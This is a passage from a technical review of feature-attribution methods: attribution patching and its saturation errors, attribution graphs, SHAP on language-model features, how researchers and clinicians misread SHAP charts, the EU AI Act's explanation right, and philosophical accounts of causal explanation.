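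The standard experiment is activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In an altered version, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the altered sentence but replaces one component's activation with its value from the original sentence. If Mary's logit then rises relative to John's, the component carried information about who gave the bag.

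Each patch requires a separate run, which soon becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation, δ is the change that the patch would make, and M is the output measure, then

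measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = δ × (slope of M at a)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an activation using gradient times input, with the difference in the activation between two runs in place of the input. When the activation is a list of numbers, it adds up the products. Nanda calculates that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Syed, Rager and Conmy found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it also identified the parts responsible for a task better than earlier automated methods based on activation patching.

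### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate uses only the slope at the starting activation, so it fails under saturation. If the output is flat there, the estimate is zero no matter how large δ is.

Attention heads often saturate. A head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, and when one token's matching score s varies alone, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a patch lowers s from 6 to −4, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.018, even though the slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025.

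| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Measured by patching | −0.980 |
| Slope at the start, times −10 | −0.025 |
| The same with a correction for curvature | −0.147 |
| Average of five slopes along the way, times −10 | −0.980 |

The ordinary estimate is about 40 times too small. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the model. In the model Pythia-12B, this corrected many cases where attribution patching had ranked an important component far too low.

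Kramár and colleagues also fix a different failure, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of the three neurons that this helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

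AtP* combines the two fixes. It ranked components better than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tested on single prompts, but they did not check whether the estimated effects were the right size. They also recommend confirming the highest-ranked components by patching, which catches false positives but does not find components that the estimate missed.

The last row of the table is Integrated Gradients, with the original activation as the baseline and the patched activation as the input. Only one component changes, so by completeness, it receives the entire measured effect if there are enough steps. Researchers often use a version that takes less compute and moves all the components together, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that this version works well with just five steps.

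### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors for 14 combinations of model and task. It reported the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. The names task is the one with John and Mary, and in the facts task the model completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
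|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

The curvature correction adds half the second derivative along the patch, multiplied by the square of the patch size. It usually helps, but it doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the names task, where the patches were too large for a local correction to work. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced that error to 18.0%.

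The remaining errors on the facts task, 41% and 64%, are puzzling. With a single component, ten steps should leave only a small error unless the output bends very sharply between steps. Errors this large suggest that something besides the straight-line approximation contributes to them.

Zhang and Wang also found that the error depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This limits how much fixing a single nearby step, as AtP* does for attention, can be expected to help. Nanda had suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the information passing between layers, was a major source of error. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching was about as inaccurate in a version of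 GPT-2 without it.

How well the estimates agree with patching also varies between models, so a check on one model may not reveal errors in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

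Attribution rankings are often good overall but can miss individual components. In GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects on the names task. The missed head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value. Zhang and Wang's curvature-based warning score flagged this head. On Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of components with errors above 50%, but almost two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

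In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a small sample of components by patching and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because many components' estimates on a single prompt are off in the same direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the method gave 17% to 26% less error than spending the same computing time on patching the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

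### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more readable substitute for a language model's neurons, made of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their actual values. This makes one feature's influence on the next linear within the replacement model, so slopes give the exact effects and saturation is no longer a problem. An attribution graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how strongly they were linked.

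The graph is exact only for the replacement model. To check it against the original model, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features there and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a step through features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

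This is good evidence for that step, since the new answer was specific and the graph had predicted it, but it doesn't confirm every link in the graph. The substitute features never reproduce the original activations perfectly, and the graph includes the missing part as unexplained error. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

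### SHAP scores for a language model's features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed compared SHAP with interventions inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each represents one concept. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

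Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, or probes, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They calculated attributions for each probe's output. Then they increased the 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

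For the neural probe, the sizes of the Integrated Gradients scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with gradient scores and 0.62 with SHAP scores, and SHAP and gradient scores had a correlation of 0.42. The correlations with the measured effects were much weaker:

| Scores | Size of score and size of effect | Sign of score and direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
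| Linear probe: its weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks a correlation that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The three methods give identical scores for a linear probe, so they count as one result. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction.

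The scores explain the probes, but the interventions change GPT-2 itself. SHAP scores describe a linear probe exactly, so the weak correlations in the first row can't be due to errors in describing the probe. The correlations may be weak because GPT-2 does not use the features as the probe does. Agreement between methods would not reveal that difference, because all the methods explain the same probe.

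The column for direction has another problem. These scores are averages over 2,000 sentences, and each sentence's score measures a feature's distance from its average in 100 background sentences from the same collection. With a linear probe, the averaged score is the probe's weight times the difference between two sample averages, which would be close to zero if both samples were large. Its sign therefore depends mostly on which sentences were sampled. The probe's weights don't have this problem, which may be why they did best at predicting direction.

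Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores. They set each feature to zero and compared the effect with both kinds of score. At first, the sentence's own scores seemed to predict the size of the effect far better. With the linear probe, their correlation with it was 0.41, compared with −0.27 for the average scores.

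Most features are inactive in any one sentence, though, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A sentence's own scores reflect which features are active in it, so they can look accurate without ranking the active features well. Xie and Al-Moubayed controlled for this by repeating the comparison with active features only:

| Active features only | Sentence's own scores | Average scores |
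|---|---|---|
| Size, linear probe | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size, neural probe | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, linear probe | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction, neural probe | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The sentence's own scores lost their advantage over the averages for size, and with the neural probe they did worse. They kept an advantage for direction, but mainly because the averages gave the wrong direction. Correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are too weak to show what a particular feature does.

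In a last test, Xie and Al-Moubayed either deleted the only emotional word in a sentence or added a short clause containing one, then checked whether SHAP scores could identify the features whose activations had changed. After an addition, a changed feature got a higher score than an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After a deletion, the figure was 52%, even though GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" had shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

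The study covers one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, which is too narrow to show how often such attributions are wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed also chose the intervention strength using a different output measure from the one in the results.

### What an ablation can establish

All these comparisons treat the measured effect of one particular replacement as the truth, but other replacements can have different effects. A researcher can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. The component may never produce zero, in which case setting it to zero gives the rest of the model an input it would never normally receive, like the impossible applicants in a marginal Shapley calculation. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of replacement and output measure can change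 which components appear important.

The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose that two components, A and B, affect an answer. The researcher can break A in a run that gives the right answer, or restore A in a run that gives the wrong one. Nanda describes the results:

| How A and B combine | Break A only | Restore A only |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | The right answer is lost | No change |
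| Either is enough | No change | The right answer returns |

In every cell marked "no change", A has a causal role that the experiment doesn't detect. A component can therefore have a causal role even when a single ablation has no effect, just as a model can use an input whose Shapley value is zero.

A large effect can mislead if the output measure is poorly chosen. In the names task, the measure is Mary's logit minus John's. Suppose it is −3 on the altered sentence and +3 on the original. Setting both logits to 0 on the altered sentence raises the measure to 0, which appears to restore half of the original behaviour, although the model no longer favours either name.

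Other components may also compensate for a disabled one. GPT-2 has heads that copy the correct name to the output, and when a researcher disables one of them, later heads that were doing little start copying the name instead. The output hardly changes, so patching measures only a small effect for the disabled head. Nanda points out that attribution patching may still flag such a head, because a slope at the starting point does not capture the full compensation. The estimate is then too large for the effect of the patch, but it correctly identifies a head that normally copies the name.

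Whether to count the later heads' compensation depends on the claim being tested. The small effect is the correct answer if the claim is about what would happen to the output without the head. To test a claim about how the model produced this output, the researcher has to stop the later heads from responding, either by fixing them at their original values or by disabling them too.

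## How researchers, clinicians and regulators read attributions

A doctor looking at a SHAP chart usually can't rerun or modify the model, and has to interpret the bars from the chart alone. Researchers have studied how people interpret attribution scores by reviewing published papers and by watching people work with explanations. Whether an interpretation is correct depends on the model, the data and the causal graph, so these studies can't settle that on their own.

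### Claims in published papers

SHAP is the usual choice in medical research. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, a 2024 review, found it in 63 of 76 studies.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. Nearly all the papers ranked features by importance, and three-quarters also described the direction in which a feature pushes the prediction. These are ordinary claims about a model, but 42.5% of the papers presented them as facts about the real outcome, such as which customers leave a company. The share was 16.1% in the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% in the other 125.

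The 42.5% figure includes any statement about how a feature relates to the real outcome, whether or not the statement is causal. The typical claims that Wang and colleagues list include a causal one, that a positive score shows a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, and a non-causal one, that people with larger scores are more likely to have the outcome.

Medicine seems to lack even a count of this kind. *Causal and associational language in observational health research* offers a method for making one, although it isn't about SHAP. The study screened 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals. Three reviewers then rated how strongly the wording about an exposure and an outcome implied causation, and rated the recommendations separately. The separate ratings are useful because researchers can describe only an association and still advise readers to act on it.

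Wang and colleagues also tested claims about the outcome on 81 simulated datasets. For each dataset, they compared the SHAP rankings of several equally accurate models. Rankings that agreed more tended to be closer to the true ranking (correlation 0.79). Agreement was much less correlated with whether the scores gave the right direction (0.33). The simulated outcomes depended only on the recorded features and noise, so the test did not cover hidden confounding.

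### Warnings and the conclusions that follow them

A paper can explicitly warn against reading attributions as causes and then describe them in causal terms, though a handful of examples can't establish how often this happens. In *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, Abegaz and Frietze (2026) used health records to predict how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs, which are diabetes and weight-loss medicines such as semaglutide. They state several times that SHAP values are not evidence of causation, but their conclusion calls body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement and lists the duration of diabetes among the "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

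The high scores for body measurements may be due in large part to how the study defined improvement. Abegaz and Frietze counted patients as improved if their body mass index was below 30 about six months after they started the drug. A patient who starts at 31 can reach that by losing just over 3% of their weight, while one who starts at 45 has to lose a third. A low starting index would therefore predict improvement even if the drug worked equally well for everyone. Abegaz and Frietze instead suggest that leaner patients may respond better because they have less insulin resistance and inflammation.

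They checked for this problem. When they redefined success as losing at least 5% of body weight, the chance that their best models ranked a success above a failure fell from 0.94 to 0.72. With the original definition, removing starting body mass index from the model lowered the figure only to 0.90, but this second check is weak because starting weight contains much of the same information. Their practical suggestions are more careful than their conclusion. They propose using the predictions to decide which patients need earlier monitoring, which requires only that the model predict well.

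Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, follow their own warning against causal readings more consistently. Their model predicts whether an egg retrieval for IVF will lead to a live birth, and the woman's age and the quality of the embryos have the largest SHAP values. They warn that a large value is not evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth. Their advice is mostly about choosing which data to collect and counselling patients, who need an accurate prediction of their chances whether or not the model's features are causes.

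In *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students*, Hu, Lin and Tang (2026) analysed 24,947 students with good mathematics results. A sense of belonging at school had the largest SHAP values for distinguishing students with low life satisfaction from those with high satisfaction. Hu and colleagues write repeatedly that this is a predictive finding, but they then recommend anti-bullying practices and peer inclusion, among other measures, because these "may help support wellbeing". This is a cautious causal claim, and other research on bullying may well justify it. The SHAP values add little support, because they could look the same if unhappiness made students feel that they didn't belong.

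Some papers leave it unclear whether they interpret attributions causally. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* states in its methods section that a positive SHAP value "indicates that the feature increases risk", which could mean the predicted risk or the patient's actual risk. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP "does not infer causality", but does so under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis".

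### What people infer from a chart

In an early user study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used SHAP and a tool for additive models. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants used several kinds of explanation of an AI model's predictions about applicants. They often read the ranking and contributions of features correctly from the attribution scores, but four of them also mistakenly took a score's sign and size to show which way the feature should change. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, such inferences from raw SHAP scores were close to random guessing.

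The participants also saw curves showing how one applicant's prediction changes as a single feature varies. These curves do give the direction of the effect, but every participant tried to judge feature importance from their shape. Another explanation gave the smallest changes that would produce a different decision, and seven participants assumed that the features it listed had mattered most to the original prediction. People seem to use whichever explanation they are given to answer whatever question they have. If so, replacing SHAP with another method would prevent some errors and encourage others.

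There is less evidence about how clinicians read attributions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, but few linked the results to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that doctors and patients often want causal information, such as why a risk is high and what would lower it. They simulated 20,000 patients to show what could happen if someone read SHAP values this way. In the simulation, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but the model's four features do not include diabetes. Insulin therefore gets the largest SHAP values, although it has no effect on kidney disease. A patient who stopped taking insulin because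 of these values would probably become more ill.

Researchers also use attributions to judge whether a model is medically plausible. Fu and colleagues, for example, count their model's reliance on established factors in its favour. A simulation by Carriero and colleagues shows how this test can mislead. Older age increases the risk of kidney disease in their simulated population, but it lowers the model's predicted risk because the data cover only hospital patients, and older people are often in hospital for other reasons. The negative scores for older age are correct for hospital patients, so a doctor who rejected the model as implausible would lose a useful predictor.

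### Shapley values for the rules of a clinical trial

In the 2021 *Nature* paper *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study who should be allowed into cancer trials. Trials often exclude patients with certain laboratory results, for example, and the researchers wanted to know which exclusions made a difference. They imitated completed trials using the health records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer.

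The scores divided up a hazard ratio among the eligibility criteria, whereas SHAP ordinarily divides up a model's prediction among its features. The criteria were the players, and the payoff was the hazard ratio, which here compares the rate of death under two treatments. For each set of criteria, the researchers selected the patients who met them and estimated the ratio. This ratio is an estimated treatment effect, so it has a causal meaning if the analysis adjusts for the confounders of treatment and survival. Trial designers can add or drop criteria, which affects the ratio by changing which patients are in the trial.

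Many common criteria had Shapley values near zero, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these criteria had little effect on the hazard ratio. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this inference. Their main theorem does not directly cover the case, since it concerns features that vary continuously, and a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't. But effects can still cancel in the average, as in this invented example with two criteria:

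| Criteria in use | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.76 |
| B | 0.74 |
| A and B | 0.78 |

Criterion A lowers the ratio by 0.04 when it is added first and raises it by 0.04 when it is added after B. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. But dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the ratio from 0.78 to 0.74.

Liu and colleagues also checked more directly by relaxing the criteria and estimating the hazard ratio again in the larger group of patients. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. This supports relaxing the criteria together, even if the Shapley values are wrong about some of them. It doesn't show that each criterion has little effect, and confounding in the health records could still bias the estimates.

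### Explanation cards and a reporting checklist

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to spell out what its users can infer from it. Their proposal is an explanation card, which adds instructions and extra checks to the usual output. In their heart disease example, the doctor might naturally draw these conclusions from the 43-year-old patient's negative SHAP value for age and a chart in which other patients' values rise with age:

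| Reading | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Similar patients have similar SHAP values for age | The values are stable near this patient |
| The model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older | The model is roughly additive near this patient |
| The predicted risk rises with age | The model is roughly additive over the ages concerned |

Attributions can be unstable even among patients who are almost the same age. In one example, SHAP values for age are positive for some of a patient's closest neighbours and negative for others. The card therefore shows the values for the 50 most similar patients, so the doctor can see how much they vary.

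If the SHAP values for all the features are stable across the group, the doctor also learns how much the predictions can vary, which a single set of SHAP values doesn't show. Suppose the model has ten features, and none of their SHAP values differs from this patient's by more than 0.02 anywhere in the group. By local accuracy, no prediction in the group can differ from this patient's by more than 0.2.

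For the other two readings, the card shows the doctor the results the group got when it reran the model with each patient's age changed.

The same group's card for loan applicants is less technical. In its example, a bank advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The card says that saving more would also work, but that the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. Without the card, an applicant who changed jobs while saving might learn this only after a second refusal.

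These cards address the model-level reading. The doctor in the example wants to decide whether to trust a prediction, not to find out what causes heart disease. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the July 2026 survey, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for research papers, partly because attribution methods often disagree. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces many such disagreements to five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Under the checklist, researchers would state the choices behind their scores.

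For SHAP, the value function and the baseline are the most important of these. Carriero and colleagues report using TreeSHAP with a random sample of 5,000 patients as the baseline. The methods sections of the weight-loss and IVF papers omit both the value function and the baseline. A reader who had both could work out which changes to the model's inputs a score describes. Reporting them would still not have justified the phrase "key drivers", because even a fully specified score describes the model's response rather than the patient's.

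### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal effects, or similarly significant ones, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Günther and colleagues note, the person is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

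Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is not among them, so it appears to apply already, but it is uncertain how far people can rely on it before the rest of the high-risk rules take effect. One of the postponed articles requires developers to give organisations the information they need to interpret a system's output, so until it applies, a bank may not have what it needs to give a good answer.

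An attribution alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. For the loan applicant with an estimate of 0.62, the bars don't show what estimate the bank requires, whether a loan officer could overrule the system, or what else the bank considered. The bank would have to explain these separately. The bars could help identify the main elements of the decision if the bank also explained the baseline. Since Article 86 concerns the decision, the bank would not have to show that missed payments cause people to default.

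EU data protection law contains a related right for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex mathematical formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A bank can find the effect of different data by changing the entries and rerunning its model. The applicant's bar of −0.12 for missed payments does not show that effect, because without missed payments the estimate would not necessarily rise by 0.12 to 0.74.

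## Philosophical accounts of causal explanation applied to attributions

An attribution can meet the minimal demand on a causal explanation and still leave out most of what the person asking wants to know. Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation needs, and a small lending rule is enough to show where. Suppose a bank approves any applicant who owns a house or has a guarantor, and refuses everyone else. If a is 1 for a house, b is 1 for a guarantor, and an output of 1 means approval, the rule is

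f(a, b) = a + b − ab

The applicant has both and gets 1. The baseline is an applicant with neither, who gets 0.

Philosophers call this approval overdetermined because it has two causes and either would have been enough. Removing only the house or only the guarantor leaves the output at 1. The slope is 1 − b for the house and 1 − a for the guarantor, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0). The Shapley calculation credits 1 point to whichever feature is added first and nothing to the other, so each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders. Integrated Gradients raises both features together from 0 to 1. At the point (α, α) both slopes are 1 − α, which averages 1/2 along the path, so each feature is again credited with 1/2.

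### The pattern behind an output

*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) applies Woodward's interventionism to explanations of a model's output. The explanation must describe the model at least roughly correctly, imply the actual output for the actual input, and correctly give a different output that the model would produce under some possible change. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a patient with no symptoms with a rare disease. If changing only the heart rate in the patient's record removes the diagnosis, the recorded heart rate helps to explain the diagnosis.

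The two shares of 1/2 and the reference value of 0 correctly imply that the output is 1 for the applicant and would be 0 for someone with neither feature. But these claims concern the two features together. The Shapley explanation is an additive formula, so it predicts 1/2 for an applicant with a house and no guarantor, while the bank's rule gives that applicant 1.

*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) defines an explanation as a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. "The bank approves anyone with a house or a guarantor" is correct for all four kinds of applicant, while the Shapley formula is correct for two. The paper also considers a generalisation better if it has a broader scope or more abstract variables. "The bank approves secured loans" would do well on both criteria, since it could still hold if the bank began to accept other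 kinds of security. A list of scores cannot supply the idea of a secured loan, because it covers only the features someone chose to score.

Image classifiers illustrate how much the choice of variables matters. Sani and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to networks that classify birds and chest X-rays. Both methods highlighted regions of the image but didn't identify which properties of those regions mattered. A user who sees a highlighted wing can't tell whether changing its colour or its shape would change the classification.

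Woodward also prefers causal relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions, a property that Yao (2021) calls stability in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. The house's effect is not stable, since the house adds 1 for an applicant without a guarantor and 0 for an applicant with one. The score of 1/2 is the average of these two effects and does not show that they differ.

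A model with many features may not follow a short rule like the bank's, so any readable explanation has to leave out most of the pattern. This is a reason to accept a single number for each feature, but a summary could also include how much each feature's effect varies, which an attribution alone does not show.

### Which features brought the output about

A theory of actual causation has the narrower aim of identifying the facts that brought about one particular outcome. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without a given fact. Neither the house nor the guarantor passes this test, so the approval would have no cause.

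Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that deals with such cases. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause if it makes a difference to the outcome once certain other variables are set to permitted values. If we first take away the guarantor, the approval depends on the house, so the house is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the guarantor. This favours the shares over the gradient, because reading the gradient as a list of causes would imply that nothing caused the approval. But the definition only classifies each feature as a cause or not, so it doesn't imply that the house caused half of the approval.

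Biradar and colleagues prefer sets of features because the Halpern-Pearl definition picks out features one at a time, which hides how they combine. They define a but-for cause as a minimal set of features that could change the output if all of them were changed. The approval has one but-for cause, the house and the guarantor together. Biradar and colleagues prove that the complete list of but-for causes is necessary and sufficient for the output. The list can be exponentially long, so they summarise it with measures such as a feature's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest but-for cause that contains it.

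The next table compares the bank's rule with two other models. All three output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline. The last column gives a's responsibility for the output being 1.

| Model | Shapley and Integrated Gradients score of a | Slope for a | Output without a | Responsibility of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab: either is enough | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ab: both are needed | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
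| (a + b)/2: each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

An applicant who sees only the two scores of 1/2 cannot tell whether losing the house would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. The scores match the effect of removing one feature only in the additive model. In the overdetermined case, they are a reasonable way to divide a total of 1 between two interchangeable contributors. That case therefore supports listing both features as causes, but not reading 1/2 as the size of an effect.

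Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, starts from the idea that people want explanations they can act on, and that such explanations are causal. Beckers defines sufficient and counterfactual explanations, uses them to define actual causation, and argues that different explanations guide action in different circumstances. If the applicant's guarantor may withdraw, it is useful to know that the house is sufficient for approval. Someone who wants to know what would lead to a refusal needs the counterfactual fact that both the house and the guarantor would have to be absent, and neither this fact nor the first follows from the shares.

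### The cost of a fixed total

Biradar and colleagues also prove a result that bears directly on local accuracy. They consider scores with these properties:

- Interchangeable features get equal scores.
- A feature that belongs to no but-for cause gets 0.
- A feature's score depends only on the but-for causes that contain it, and never falls when it gains more of them.

If a feature's score depends only on the but-for causes it belongs to, and interchangeable features get equal scores, the scores cannot always add up to the same fixed total. When the output is a, where a is the house, the house is the only but-for cause at (1, 1) and must get the whole total of 1. When the output is ab, where b is the guarantor, removing the house alone still changes the output, so the house belongs to the same but-for cause as before and must again get 1. The guarantor is now interchangeable with the house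 and must also get 1, which makes the total 2.

A score with a fixed total must therefore depend on what the other features do. In a larger example from Biradar and colleagues, a program with four approval rules refuses an applicant, and the applicant's age belongs to three of the four but-for causes of the refusal. When they delete two of the rules, age belongs to only two causes. Yet its Shapley score, calculated from which sets of features could change the decision, rises from 0.42 to 0.67 because fewer causes share the total. A division of credit should behave this way, but the higher score does not mean that age has a larger causal role.

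In practice, the method of summarising may matter less than what it summarises. Biradar and colleagues calculated six summaries, including Shapley's, for 1,000 people in census data and a small decision tree. Most pairs of summaries agreed closely, with average similarities above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. This agreement doesn't justify SHAP, because its value function averages the model's outputs instead of measuring whether a set of features could change the decision.

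### Why this output rather than another

Research on explanation suggests that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept that Shapley values can answer a question of this kind but doubt that it is the question people ask. With a dataset as the baseline, the question is why the model gave this output rather than the average. If the bank's model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves three-quarters of applicants, the average is 0.75, which is not the output for any applicant.

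Using a single baseline applicant avoids this problem but doesn't settle which comparison to make. The person wants their outcome compared with a different one, such as a refusal. Many inputs may lead to a refusal, and each can give different scores when used as the baseline, so someone has to find out which comparison the person has in mind. This supports Watson's view that an explanation should be an exchange between the explainer and the person asking instead of a finished product.

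Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values average over all comparisons, whereas people select the ones that matter. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which either of two mutations makes a beetle grow long wings, but only at certain temperatures. If a beetle has both mutations, neither was necessary, so people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature. A Shapley calculation divides the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

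The division is closer to Lipton's preference than this suggests. With a baseline that has neither the temperature nor the mutations, the temperature completes the set of conditions in four of the six possible orders, and each mutation does so in one. The temperature therefore scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The necessary condition scores much higher, but the reader can't tell why from the numbers.

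Another example from Kumar and colleagues is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If there are two features with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, but raising the second by the same amount doubles it. The equal scores can still be defended as a measure of what happens when a feature is replaced with its average, since replacing either one would bring the output to zero. But they would mislead someone who wanted to know about small changes.

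### Severe tests

Watson argues that explanations of models should meet the same standard of evidence as other causal claims. The standard comes from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, who holds that we have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Popular attribution methods generally report no error rates, so users can't tell how rigorously a particular explanation has been tested.

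Exact Shapley values add up correctly for every model, so checking the sum does not severely test any causal claim. The claim that the approval depended on the house fails a severe test, which is to remove the house and rerun the bank's rule.

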